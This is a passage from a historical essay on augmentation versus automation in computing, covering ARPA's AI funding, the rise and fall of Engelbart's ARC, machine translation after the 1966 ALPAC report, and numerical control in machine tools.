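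In the same year Lawrence Roberts, who had come to ARPA to build the ARPANET, became head of IPTO and gave AI its own line in the budget. Officials and members of Congress could now ask what AI in particular had produced. The National Academies found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, but ARPA demanded more interim reports and more tangible results.

Roberts's speech programme shows how hard it was to agree on what counted as a result. He started it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, and wanted a computer that could understand 10,000 English words from any speaker. His advisory board, which included Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words, a quiet room, a few speakers and a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and hoped to continue for another five. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest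 to the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had settled the test details at the outset. Some ARPA managers judged the programme a failure, while Telepolis reports that it met its milestones. ARPA did not extend it for the second five years.

The work did eventually produce an aid for people. At Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker took a statistical approach to speech, using what mathematicians call hidden Markov models. In simplified form, their method gives each possible sentence a score:

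P(sound | words) × P(words)

P(sound | words) is the probability that someone saying those words would make that sound, and P(words) is the probability that anyone would say those words in that order. "For sale" and "four sale" sound the same, so P(words) decides between them. The Bakers founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and in 1997 it released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The program grew out of a project more than twenty years earlier to make machines understand speech, and it served people who preferred talking to typing.

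Britain had a similar dispute. Its research council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no expertise in AI, to survey the field. In his 1973 report, Lighthill credited AI's successes to older disciplines and was especially harsh about robots. The report prompted the Pentagon to set up its own panel, which included several leading AI researchers but raised some of the same questions. ARPA then moved money away from robotics. SRI, the home of Shakey, was among the institutions that suffered, so its robot group and Engelbart's group both lost favour with ARPA, their shared sponsor, within a few years.

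Licklider returned to run IPTO in January 1974 and found that he could start far fewer projects than before. ARPA's director now expected every proposal to have milestones. A year later George Heilmeier took over the agency and asked which part of the military needed each project. In a message to the leading AI laboratories on 2 April 1975, Licklider warned of a growing tendency at the top of ARPA "to devalue basic research".

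Licklider wrote that ARPA had spent more than $50 million on AI in just over ten years, and that defence officials wanted to know where the intelligent weapons were. Heilmeier wanted computers that could read Morse code through interference, pick key words out of speech and help with sonar. He also wanted IPTO to solve the military's software problems. He did not plan to cut the AI budget for the coming year, but the same money now had to pay for applications too, and he hoped civilian agencies would take over more of the basic research.

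Licklider defended AI largely by its value to people who used computers. IPTO was telling Heilmeier that interactive debugging and much of time-sharing had come out of AI research. When Licklider listed one goal from each of his programmes, he chose for AI a system to guide poorly trained mechanics through the repair of complex equipment. He was fighting for a budget, so he had reason to give AI as much credit as he could. Licklider had proposed man-computer symbiosis in 1960, and he was now using aids to human work to justify funding for intelligent machines.

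Licklider left later that year. By custom he would have picked his successor, but Heilmeier chose an Army colonel, David Russell. Licklider came to think that he might have misjudged Heilmeier, who went on to promote AI at Texas Instruments. Skinner's *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012) presents Heilmeier as an effective mediator between the Pentagon and the researchers.

ARPA stopped funding ARC's research in 1974, the year before Heilmeier arrived, so he cannot have closed it. The Mansfield Amendment is not enough to explain the closure either, because ARC kept growing for two or three years after it passed, and the main AI centres survived the same demands. ARPA had become less patient with all its contractors, but ARC had problems of its own.

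### The library and the PODs

One of these began in April 1967, when Engelbart volunteered at a meeting of IPTO's contractors for a job that nobody else wanted, running the Network Information Center for the planned ARPANET. The center would record what each computer on the network offered and how to use it. His staff were unhappy when he told them. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) reconstructs what followed from ARC's own computer files.

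Engelbart wanted the information centre to be more than a library, because the next stage of bootstrapping needed users beyond ARC's own programmers and he thought he could find them on the network. ARPA gave him little guidance. When he asked the other contractors what they wanted, some said the network hardly needed an information centre, while others expected the centre to lead the development of common rules.

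ARC built an ambitious service anyway. Its Journal gave every document a permanent number and stored it unaltered, so that readers could follow links from a decision back to the arguments behind it. The staff filed more than 30,000 items in five years. The Journal also carried mail, which suited people who all used one time-shared computer. Elsewhere on the ARPANET, programmers wrote cruder mail programs that sent messages between computers. Users preferred those, and the Journal never caught on outside the laboratory.

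In January 1972 Richard Watson, who worked on the information service, reported that outsiders regarded it as "somewhat of a joke". In October 1973 he said that research and service were interfering with each other. The service ran on software that the researchers were constantly changing, and its staff tended to see the network's needs in terms of what NLS could do. Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the information centre, replied that her colleagues treated it as a "foster child".

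Engelbart also experimented on the laboratory. He believed that organisations had to develop along with their tools, so in January 1972 he divided the staff into four groups called PODs and required each to meet for at least two hours a week. The groups discussed children, drugs and the meaning of life, and later turned to Engelbart. People complained that the laboratory lacked clear roles and goals, and that he went off alone and came back with surprises. A consultant concluded that the leader's relations with his staff dominated ARC more than they would most workplaces. Some members turned to Erhard Seminars Training (EST), a commercial self-improvement course. Engelbart offered to pay half the fee and later joined EST's board.

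There are fewer written sources for what happened next. Bardini and Friedewald base their description of EST's effect largely on a fictionalised account by the computer scientist Jacques Vallée, which they interpret using a theory of how crowds choose scapegoats. Vallée later stood by the story, and other staff remembered the episode vividly, but this is weak evidence about why the laboratory failed. Bill English, Jeff Rulifson and other builders of NLS left for PARC in 1970 and 1971, before the PODs first met, so the experiments did not cause the most damaging departures.

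ARPA continued to pay for the information centre after it stopped paying for ARC's research. By 1974 the centre was a separate project under Feinler, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, and SRI ran it until 1991. In late 1975 Engelbart asked the other laboratories in his division to subsidise new ideas that had no sponsor. They agreed, but the division had a bad year and much of the money never came.

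After removing Engelbart, SRI sold the software to Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Bardini and Friedewald date the sale to 1977, while SRI dates it to the beginning of 1978. Tymshare renamed the system Augment and also hired Engelbart. He recalled in Eklund's *Interview with Douglas Engelbart* (1994) that the company would not let him talk to customers.

### Why ARC failed

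Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision*, drawing on a book by Bardini, attributes the neglect partly to competition from AI, which interested computer scientists more than augmentation did. The funding history gives this little support. ARPA was pressing AI researchers for results in the same years, and SRI's robot group suffered too. The competitors who hired Engelbart's staff were also building aids for people. Engelbart remembered other researchers telling him that they were using displays better than he was, that users were moving to menus, and that he was "too complex".

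Poor management is a better supported explanation, and some of the evidence comes from Engelbart. In *Douglas Engelbart, Interview 2* (Adams and Lowood, 1987), he said that running a small electronics company in 1957 had taught him "I'm not very effective as a manager". At ARC he disliked administration and did not appoint deputies until about 1972. He also stayed with large shared computers when some of his staff expected small ones to arrive, although he had resented being made to use a shared machine in 1963. Bad management helps to explain why the laboratory closed, but not why other groups copied so little of NLS, which they had been free to imitate since the 1968 demonstration.

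Alan Kay, who worked at PARC, thought NLS was too hard to learn. He said Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and that "most people don't want to learn the violin". SRI adds that the software fitted ARC's own way of working and kept changing, so government agencies struggled to adapt it to theirs, a risk that bootstrapping had always carried. But some outsiders did learn the system, and in 1978 five or six large computers on the ARPANET were running it for dozens of organisations, including IPTO.

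Macroresilience accepts Kay's explanation for the mass market but not for professionals, who might be expected to learn a difficult tool, as a barista learns to use a complicated coffee machine. The essay proposes that employers had no economic use for more skilled users. An employer cares about the combined output of person and machine, and can often raise it more cheaply by improving the machine and hiring people who are easier to replace. The author had worked in derivatives trading and seen banks move traders' know-how into software.

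This may be true of many jobs, but the evidence comes from factories and banks, not from NLS's customers. The customer whose loss did the most harm was ARPA, a research agency with no wage bill to cut. Gene Golovchinsky, commenting on the essay, also objected that the more demanding a task is, the less the controls should distract from it, so a tool for experts need not be difficult to use. If he is right, Engelbart was wrong to treat the two kinds of difficulty as inseparable, and even an employer who wanted skilled staff would have had reason to reject NLS.

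The information service and the loss of the original engineers seem to have done the most damage. ARC had taken on users whose needs it did not understand and had lost many of the people best able to redesign NLS for them. Both problems were visible by early 1972, two years before ARPA stopped funding the lab.

### What PARC kept and dropped

At PARC, the engineers from ARC joined a computing group that Robert Taylor, Engelbart's former sponsor, had assembled. Some of the newcomers wanted to run a version of NLS on a network of minicomputers. Kay and others wanted a separate computer for each person, and a simpler programming language called Smalltalk. The advocates of separate computers won, and the first Alto ran in 1973.

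The Alto's screen took up nearly half of the computer's standard 128 kilobytes of memory. The machine used one bit for every dot on the display, an arrangement called a bitmap, so a program could draw any shape by changing the bits. The screen was 606 dots across and 808 down, which required 489,648 bits, or about 61 kilobytes. ARC's 1965 display showed 16 lines of 63 characters, which would need about one kilobyte at a byte per character. With some sixty times as much memory, the Alto's screen could show different typefaces, pictures and overlapping windows.

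| Feature of NLS | What happened to it at PARC |
|---|---|
| Mouse | Kept, with a rolling ball in place of the wheels |
| Editing on a screen | Kept, and extended to pages that looked like the printed result |
| Five-key keyset | Offered as an option on the Alto, then abandoned |
| Files arranged as outlines, with links between statements | Left out of the main writing programs |
| One shared computer holding everyone's work | Replaced by personal machines on a local network |

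PARC also changed what the user had to remember. In NLS, a user deleted a word by giving the command and then pointing to the word, and a letter key might type a letter or start a command, depending on the state of the program. PARC researchers developed an editor in which the user selected the word first and then chose what to do with it, and a letter key always typed its letter. Beginners could use it almost at once, without the training Engelbart expected of users. According to SRI, he worried that personal computing as PARC practised it would automate intelligence more than augment it.

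Xerox made well over a thousand Altos but did not market them as an ordinary product. In 1981 it released the Star, an expensive office computer whose interface Charles Irby of ARC had helped to design. Steve Jobs and a group of Apple engineers had visited PARC in 1979, and several PARC researchers later moved to Apple. Apple released the Macintosh in 1984, with a mouse, windows and icons for documents and folders. Apple and Xerox each paid SRI $45,000 for a licence to the mouse. SRI estimates that it earned about $150,000 in total from mouse licences. The income was small because the patent expired in 1987, just as sales were taking off.

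### What would have appeared without ARC

A direct line of people and designs therefore runs from ARC through PARC to the Macintosh. This line shows where Apple's version of these features came from, but not whether computers would have lacked them without it. The work of people outside the line is better evidence on that question.

ARC had a mouse on a workstation by June 1965, and Telefunken was advertising its own in October 1968, two months before Engelbart's demonstration. Telefunken's engineers had turned upside down a tracking ball they already made for air traffic control. ARC was three or four years ahead, assuming the Germans had not seen SRI's earlier reports. The lead made little difference to ordinary users, because few had a screen to point at until the 1980s. PARC later used a ball in its mouse, which brought the design closer to Telefunken's. ARC probably did influence which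 device became standard, because its veterans brought the mouse to PARC along with test results in its favour. Without those veterans, the Alto might have had a tracking ball or a pen.

ARC had no clear lead in hypertext, text with links that a reader can follow on a computer. Ted Nelson, an American writer, published the word in 1965, and from 1967 he worked with Andries van Dam at Brown University on a linked-text editor for an IBM mainframe. Nelson and Engelbart had both read Vannevar Bush, so their projects shared an older source. Van Dam saw the 1968 demonstration and used some of its ideas in his next system, which is some evidence of influence. But the designers of the Alto and the Macintosh did not adopt links along with the mouse. Most people first used links on the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed at the European physics laboratory CERN around 1990. Bardini and Friedewald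 note that people often call NLS a precursor of such systems, but coming earlier does not show that NLS sped up their development.

The graphical interface had several origins. Sutherland's 1963 drawing program, Sketchpad, was developed independently of NLS. PLATO, a teaching system at the University of Illinois, had terminals with flat plasma touchscreens by 1972, and its users soon had message boards and live chat. The dots on a plasma screen stayed lit by themselves, so PLATO could show graphics without the large display memory that the Alto needed. Neither system had the Alto's combination of overlapping windows, a mouse and documents that looked like paper.

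ARC influenced that combination, but its influence is hard to separate from that of other work. Kay said that the 1968 demonstration changed his life, but he also knew Sketchpad. The price of memory limited how early anyone could sell such a machine. Even with ARC's help and Xerox's money, eleven years passed between the first Alto and the Macintosh. Meanwhile, cheap microprocessors and the enthusiasm of hobbyists led to the Altair in 1975 and the Apple II in 1977, neither of which came with a mouse or windows.

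ARC probably sped up the invention of the mouse by a few years and helped shape the graphical interface. The record does not show that any of the three technologies would have been missing without it. This finding about one laboratory does not extend to all public spending on augmentation, since Sketchpad and PLATO were also designed to aid people and depended on government money. Without any such spending, the delay might have been much longer, but not indefinite, because AI researchers wanted interactive computers for their own work. Skinner goes further and calls AI and its wider circles "absolutely central" to the personal computer, citing the editing programs and online news readers that people at MIT and Stanford wrote for themselves.

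The strongest argument that ARC's closure was a loss is that PARC left out shared editing. Engelbart and Paxton had worked on one document from two places in 1968, but most office workers had no convenient way to do this until web-based editors appeared in the mid-2000s, even though the computers and networks of the 1990s could have supported it. A healthier ARC might have shortened the delay. However, Tymshare and its successor, McDonnell Douglas, kept offering Augment to customers through the 1980s, and few wanted it.

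## Machine translation after funders turned to aids for translators in 1966

In 1966 a committee advising the American government concluded that nobody was close to useful automatic translation. It recommended funding linguistics and ways to help human translators. Over the next two decades, Canada, the European Community and Japan backed automatic systems. Their contrast with America is the closest the history of computing comes to a natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher put similar groups on different paths. But the American agencies largely ignored the committee's proposals. They responded to its doubts by ending most funding for automation, without spending much on augmentation.

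### What the committee measured

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated 49 carefully chosen Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six grammar rules. Hutchins (2001), in *Machine translation over fifty years*, sees little scientific value in the demonstration but credits it with attracting large-scale funding. Ten years later the sponsors, who included the Defense Department and the CIA, wanted advice on what to do next. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories.

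The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966), defined machine translation as producing useful text with no human translator or editor, and concluded that nobody had yet translated general scientific writing by that standard. It printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. The Russian term for guinea pigs literally means "sea pigs", and one system translated it as "maritime piglets". Another translated the phrase for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics".

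The US Air Force was already running a system in Ohio that translated about 100,000 Russian words a day. People then corrected the output, a step called post-editing. The committee compared the cost with that of human translation.

| Source of the translation | Cost per 1,000 words | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Publications Research Service, a government office using part-time specialists | $16 | English words, overhead included |
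| Air Force's outside contractors | $33 | Russian words, contractor's overhead included |
| Air Force's machine, with post-editing | $36 | Russian words, overhead and equipment left out |
| Air Force's own translators | $40 | Russian words, overhead left out |

The first figure looks slightly too low beside the others, because an English translation usually has more words than its Russian original. Even so, better software alone would not have closed the gap. Post-editing made up 31 per cent of the machine's cost, and reassembling the pages with their figures and equations another 40 per cent. If the output had needed no correction, the price would have fallen only to about $25. The machine did not save time either. The computer translated some 7,500 words an hour, but an average document took 109 days to go through the whole process, while the Joint Publications Research Service promised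 50 pages in 15 days.

In a test using physics papers, people who read raw machine output scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension than people who read a human translation, and they read 21 per cent more slowly. Post-editing cut the loss of comprehension to 13 per cent in physics, but only from 25 per cent to 23 in the earth sciences.

The committee also doubted that the government needed more translation. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. Some 500 translators were looking for work through the federal employment office in Washington, which had no full-time vacancies for them.

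ALPAC was more hopeful about a system at the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim. A translator underlined unfamiliar technical terms in an English text, an operator punched them onto cards, and a computer printed their German equivalents in the order they appeared. In a trial, two translators worked on the same text, one with this glossary and one with ordinary dictionaries, then swapped methods for a second text. Another pair did the same with two more texts. The glossary cut average working time by about 40 per cent and errors by a third. Only four people took part, but the difference was large, and swapping methods made it less likely that one translator's skill explained it.

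The committee distinguished between the arrangement in Mannheim, where the machine helped a translator, and the one in Ohio, where people made up for the machine's deficiencies. Licklider had complained in 1960 that automated systems used people in this second way. By the time of the committee's work he was at IBM, and he told the committee that he would not advise the company to start a machine translation service.

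Hutchins (1996) accepts in *ALPAC* that the committee was right about quality but finds its case one-sided. Two of the four systems it sampled were still prototypes, and it compared them with the 1954 program, which had been built to handle sentences chosen in advance. When the committee tested post-editing, eight translators found it harder than translating, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, yet in its main report the committee quoted at length a critic who had found it a waste of time. The committee also considered only the American government's need to read Russian, and ignored businesses that had to publish in several languages.

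### Where the money went

ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and closely related subjects at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks American machine translation research received closer to $12–13 million. ALPAC's total included almost $1.4 million for linguistics at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation. It also included nearly $12 million from the armed services with no recipients listed, and much of that probably paid for computer equipment.

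No comparable total exists for the years after 1966, so we have to judge the fall from individual projects. Several ended before the report appeared, with the universities of Washington and Michigan stopping in 1962, Harvard in 1964 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1965. Georgetown had received no money since 1963. When Nelson (1967) covered the report for *Science*, only a few American institutions still had projects. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The report therefore ended a programme that was already shrinking and made it hard to start another.

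Pierce asked for $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, at four or five centres. This would have increased the budget, since the disputed $20 million works out at only $2 million a year, but the agencies did not adopt his plan. Martin Kay, a computational linguist (not the Alan Kay of Smalltalk), wrote in *Automatic Translation of Natural Languages* (1973) that for almost ten years any application involving language and computers met "a swift and categorical refusal", and that nobody acted on the committee's positive recommendations. Kay worked in the field that lost the money, and the survival of the Texas and Wayne State projects shows that he exaggerated. Still, his account fits the timing of the aids that followed, most of which came from Europe or from private companies.

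The Air Force, meanwhile, kept using machine translation. In 1970 it replaced its system with SYSTRAN, written by Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project. An informal test that Kay describes suggests the new system was hardly better. A researcher had the old system translate a 1,085-word paper in 1964 and the new one translate it in 1971. SYSTRAN left more words untranslated, 2.3 per cent against 1.2, though it offered fewer alternative meanings. Editors changed about 35 per cent of its words and worked at about 400 words an hour, while translators starting from scratch managed about 450.

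### From term banks to translation memory

The first aids were term banks, computerised stores of technical terms and their equivalents in other languages. In *Linguistic data banks and the technical translator* (1971), Friedrich Krollmann, who had reported the Mannheim trial, described one at West Germany's Federal Bureau of Languages. The paper is organised around ALPAC's recommendations, but the bureau's glossary system had been running since 1965. Translators checked the terms they received and sent back corrections, adding about 60,000 entries a year. Krollmann also suggested keeping finished translations on tape, so that a translator could search for a passage and see it on a screen.

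In the United States, *Time-sharing and computer-aided translation* (Lippmann and Plath, 1970) started from ALPAC's account of Mannheim and described an experimental IBM system meant to remove the wait for a printed glossary. A translator could type a draft, look up terms and consult a colleague at another terminal. No professional translators had used the system for any length of time, which Lippmann and Plath considered the test that mattered.

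At RAND, Kay had helped to build a system that attempted the whole translation and prompted a person for help whenever a word or sentence was ambiguous. The person did not need to know the target language, because the questions were only about the meaning of the original. By 1980 Kay was at Xerox PARC and wanted the human translator to direct the work. *The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation* (Kay, 1997), which circulated at PARC in 1980 and appeared in a journal in 1997, proposed a "translator's amanuensis", a word processor with a few simple aids for translators. Like Licklider, Kay saw augmentation as a stage on the way to automation, and he thought that gradual improvements might eventually turn the amanuensis into an automatic translator.

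The most important aid was translation memory, a store of past translations that a program searches for sentences similar to a new one. A system at the European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg, which ALPAC also described, came close to this in the 1960s. To help translators with difficult terms, it printed the stored sentences that shared the most words with the one being translated. Peter Arthern, a translator for the Council of the European Communities, proposed the full version in *Machine Translation and Computerized Terminology Systems* (1978). He complained that colleagues wasted time retranslating passages that official documents had quoted from one another. His system would store every text with its translations, compare each new sentence with the store and print the nearest match. This became one of the main alternatives to automatic translation, but the idea grew partly out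 of trials of an automatic system, SYSTRAN, which had made officials reconsider how the whole office produced documents.

Commercial programs use their own formulas to score a match, but the basic method is simple. Suppose a translator has to put this sentence into French:

*Close the outlet valve before starting the main pump.*

The memory holds two similar sentences with their translations:

- A: *Close the inlet valve before starting the pump.*
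- B: *Open the outlet valve before starting the main pump.*

The program counts the smallest number of words it would have to add, remove or replace to turn the stored sentence into the new one. It then calculates

score = 1 − d / n

where d is that number of changes and n is the length of the longer sentence. Sentence A needs two changes, replacing "inlet" with "outlet" and adding "main". The new sentence has nine words, so A scores 1 − 2/9, or 78 per cent. Sentence B needs only one change and scores 89 per cent. The program therefore offers B's translation first, *Ouvrez la vanne de sortie avant de démarrer la pompe principale*, and highlights the difference. The translator changes *Ouvrez* to *Fermez* and saves the new pair for next time.

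The best match gives the opposite instruction, because the score measures shared words, not meaning. This does little harm if a translator reads the suggestion, and correcting one word is much quicker than typing the whole French sentence. But an automatic system that copied the best match could wreck the pump.

The calculation was easy, but storage was expensive. A hundred thousand sentence pairs, at a hundred characters a sentence, take up about 20 million characters. Storing that much text required a large computer's disks in the 1970s, but an ordinary office machine could hold it by 1990. Companies started selling complete workstations for translators in the early 1990s. Ferguson (2019), in *The Past and Present of Translation Memory Technology*, dates widespread use to a Windows program released in 1995. Ferguson was a marketing manager for the firm selling that program, so the claim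 to have been first deserves some caution, but the date fits the spread of cheap personal computers.

Public research money did little to develop tools for translators. According to Hutchins's *Retrospect and prospect in computer-based translation* (1999), nearly all research in the 1980s went into automatic methods, leaving companies to meet translators' needs. Translators had asked for such tools, and Hutchins writes that the workstation let them use as much or as little of the machine as they wanted.

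### Places that kept paying for automation

Canada's bilingual policy created more translation work than the country's translators could keep up with. A group at the University of Montreal began developing an automatic system in 1970. Its Météo program started translating public weather bulletins in 1976 and stayed in service for more than two decades. Forecasts suit machine translation because they use a small vocabulary and repeat the same sentence patterns. The group then tried aircraft maintenance manuals, but the software could not handle their long strings of nouns, and the project ended in 1981. The group's method for manipulating sentences contributed to the programming language Prolog.

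The European Commission bought an English–French version of SYSTRAN in 1976 and later added other languages. Xerox used SYSTRAN to translate its manuals and almost eliminated post-editing, but only by restricting the words and sentence structures its writers could use. The European Community's more ambitious project, Eurotra, was supposed to translate between all its official languages without human help. By the end of the 1980s, Eurotra had trained many researchers but was not close to producing a working system.

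In Japan, Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Sharp and Toshiba developed translation software during the 1980s. Many of their systems required people to simplify the text beforehand and correct it afterwards. Customers bought something closer to the Air Force's arrangement than to the independent translator researchers had promised in the 1950s.

Continued funding therefore produced useful systems for narrow subjects and rough drafts for wider ones, but not good general translation. In 1999 Hutchins still saw wrong pronouns, tenses and prepositions, and judged that unedited output was not much better than in the 1970s. Several well-funded programmes had pursued general translation for two decades after American funders withdrew, and all had run into similar difficulties.

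### Human translations become training data

Most of these systems relied on rules that linguists wrote by hand. At the end of the 1980s, an IBM group tried to do without such rules, encouraged by the success of statistics in speech recognition. Their system, Candide, learned from the debates of the Canadian parliament, which human translators had put into both English and French. To translate a French sentence, such a system looks for the English sentence with the highest value of

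P(French | English) × P(English)

This is the Bakers' formula for speech, with a French sentence in place of the sound and an English one in place of the words. IBM's program matched sentences and words in the two versions of the debates and estimated how often each word corresponded to another. According to Hutchins, almost half the phrases it translated either matched the human version or were acceptable alternatives, which surprised most researchers. ARPA supported the project in the 1990s, so the American government was again paying for automatic translation.

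Candide depended on translators' work but little on their tools, since parliament would have published both versions without them. Translation memories became training data later. The European Commission released a large memory of EU legislation in 2007, and in 2013 it introduced a statistical system trained on its own translators' stored work. Few translators can have expected, when they began using the tools, that the corrected sentences they saved would also be used to train translation systems.

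From about 2014, researchers replaced the separate statistical parts with neural networks, which adjust millions of internal numbers until their output resembles the human examples. Google began moving its public translation service to this method in 2016. The following year, Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design they first tested on translating English into German and French. Today's large language models, which developed from the transformer, learn to translate mainly by predicting text in many languages, much of it never paired with a translation.

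In 1999 Hutchins expected machines to take repetitive manuals and rough translations that nobody would otherwise pay for, while people kept law, literature and sensitive correspondence. The division is now less clear, because a language model can produce a fluent draft of almost anything. In a common arrangement, the translation memory supplies sentences that a translator has already approved, a model drafts the rest, and the translator checks both. The translator also knows what the client means, keeps the text consistent with earlier documents, and takes responsibility for mistakes. Fluency makes checking harder in one respect, because a translator who would easily spot "maritime piglets" can miss a smoothly written sentence that has "open" where it should have "close".

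Measurements from the 1960s and 1970s cannot show how much this checking is worth in 2026. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the old comparison with current systems, giving one group of readers raw translations and another group corrected ones, and recording what each group misunderstood. One of ALPAC's findings may still apply to pay. Its translators took as long to post-edit as to translate, yet they were willing to post-edit for less money.

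### Did ALPAC change what was built?

ALPAC's report did not give rise to the tools, since Mannheim and Luxembourg had theirs before it came out and Harvard researchers had been compiling an automatic dictionary for translators in the 1950s. *The origins of the translator's workstation* (Hutchins, 1998) traces later components to proposals from the 1970s and early 1980s that were often independent of one another. The report did publicise the idea, as Krollmann's article and the IBM experiment show, and may have brought some aids forward by a few years. But the spread of translation memory followed cheap storage and personal computers much more closely than the committee's advice.

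It is harder to judge whether ALPAC delayed automation. It probably postponed some American systems for narrow subjects, since Canada had one working by 1976. For general translation, the failure of better-funded programmes elsewhere suggests that money was not the main obstacle. Statistical translation, the method that eventually succeeded, needed large collections of computer-readable translated text and machines fast enough to process them. In 1966 typists were still punching Russian articles onto cards or tape. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation had suggested using statistics in 1949, and RAND had experimented with them in the 1950s, so statistical translation might have come some years earlier if American research had stayed strong. But it probably could not have worked well before the 1980s.

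This is therefore a poor experiment on the effects of choosing augmentation, because the limits of computers held back automatic translation and translation memory at the same time. When those limits eased, both advanced within a few years of each other. Canada and the European Community also had different needs from the United States. They had to publish in several languages by law, while American agencies mainly wanted to read Russian and had plenty of people who could translate it. The report also influenced other countries, where many scientists came to believe because of it that machine translation was hopeless.

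The strongest argument that the cuts did lasting harm is that they drove researchers out of the field and kept students from entering it. Kay thought that refusing to fund even modest projects had done inventive researchers a disservice, though he also believed that those who stayed had produced a more mature discipline. It is impossible to know how many students chose another subject because of the cuts, or whether any of them would have tried IBM's method in 1980.

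## Computers built around skilled workers in factories and newspapers, 1950 to 1990

The argument over machine translation was mostly about quality and cost, but in metalworking and newspaper printing people argued openly about power, especially whether a computer would leave decisions with skilled workers or move them to an office. In the 1950s, American manufacturers automated their machine tools with the method that relied less on machinists. In the 1970s and 1980s, Scandinavian trade unions and a group of European engineers tried to build systems that kept skilled people in charge.

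### Two ways to automate a machine tool

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal into shape. Traditionally, a machinist moved the cutter with cranks and levers while watching, listening and measuring. Most machine tools make small batches of many different parts, so an automatic version needs new instructions for each part. In *Social choice in machine design* (1979) and *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued 2011), the historian David Noble studied how manufacturers chose between two sources for those instructions. He relied heavily on interviews with the engineers.

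A machinist programmed a record-playback machine by making the first part by hand while a tape recorder stored the machine's movements. When the tape was played back, motors repeated the movements and cut more parts. Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee demonstrated such a system at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, in 1947. It was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, matching the template-tracing machines of the day.

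In numerical control, a programmer worked from a drawing to write the cutter's path as a list of numbers, which the machine read from a tape. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949 and hired a laboratory at MIT to develop it. The laboratory showed its first machine in 1952. ASME (1958), the American mechanical engineers' society, explained in its magazine that cutting a flat outline required two motors and cutting a solid shape required three.

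Straight cuts are easy to program. Suppose the cutter has to move in a straight line, 3 inches along one axis and 4 along the other. The distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 inches. At 10 inches a minute the cut takes half a minute, so one motor must move it at 6 inches a minute and the other at 8.

Curves take more work. One method replaces a curve with short straight cuts. On a circle of radius r, a cut of length s strays from the true curve by at most about

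e = s² / 8r

To keep the error to a thousandth of an inch on a 10-inch radius, each cut can be no longer than about 0.28 inches, so a quarter circle takes 56 cuts. The programmer must also allow for the width of the cutter, because its centre runs to one side of the finished edge. A wing panel that curves in two directions needs many such passes, and a machine that also tilts the cutter needs up to five numbers for every step. Graduate students at MIT calculated the first programs by hand, but the laboratory soon began using a computer.

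Record-playback was only partly a form of augmentation. Holmes's manager, Harry Palmer, called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", because a firm could record its best people and hire cheaper operators to run the tapes. Playback needed no machinist, so the method kept skill in the workshop only because every new or altered part needed a new recording.

### The Air Force as customer

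Noble argued that military money and managers' wish for control decided the outcome. The evidence about money is strong. The armed services spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. Up to 1953, only one machine-tool builder, Giddings and Lewis, had invested its own money in the method. In 1955, its promoters persuaded the Air Force to change a planned purchase of template-tracing machines to numerically controlled ones, although only one complete example existed, in the MIT laboratory. The Air Force paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 machines in its suppliers' factories, and paid the suppliers to learn how to use them.

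Douglas Ross at MIT designed APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), a general programming language that could direct a cutter along five axes. The Air Force pushed the industry to adopt it as a standard. APT needed a large computer and programmers with mathematical training, and it remained unreliable for years. Aircraft companies could put up with this because the government reimbursed their costs and added a profit. Small workshops had no such help, and Noble thought the standard held back simpler languages for a decade.

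Noble relied on engineers' recollections for evidence of managers' motives. An engineer from a leading machine-tool company had told the GE team, "Do what I say, not what I do". Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer at GE, recalled that managers liked numerical control because they could write down what they wanted and there was "no need to get your hands dirty, or argue". At a plant in Connecticut, Noble asked two managers why machine operators could not write their own programs. They replied that operators would not know how to set cutting speeds or understand the programming language. Noble pointed out that operators already adjusted the speeds on ordinary machines and often read the tapes to see what was coming. One of the managers then admitted that they did not want operators to program the machines.

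### Shapes that nobody could cut by hand

Historians disagreed sharply about Noble's book, whose reception the Society for the History of Technology calls "distinctly polarized". One objection is that record-playback can only reproduce what a machinist can already do. The new jets needed wing sections and engine blades with complicated curves, and nobody could guide a cutter along four or five axes at once by hand. Noble conceded this and acknowledged that numerical control promised larger savings on templates and on the fixtures that hold a part in place. The Air Force therefore had a good technical reason for choosing numerical control.

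GE's machine had faults of its own. The motors introduced a small error during recording and another during playback. The demonstration model used about 200 electronic tubes, worked in only two dimensions and could not yet play a tape faster than the machinist had recorded it. Holmes believed more work would solve these problems, but GE moved him to another job around 1950. The company also sold its controls only to machine-tool builders, so the small workshops that might have wanted record-playback never heard of it. Holmes concluded that the technology was "ahead of its time in that no one wanted it".

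Noble answered that most metalworking did not need five axes. This is plausible, and the experience of the Canadian inventor Eric Leaver gives it some support. Leaver considered numerical control, rejected it as too expensive and complicated, and built a record-playback lathe in 1947. He had no sentimental attachment to machinists, and had co-written a magazine article called "Machines Without Men" the year before. But his company had started with $10,000 and could not afford to patent the invention. Rough Type's *The politics of programming* describes another alternative, Specialmatic, which a machinist could set up and program at the machine. The trade magazine *American Machinist* praised it, but it never found a market either.

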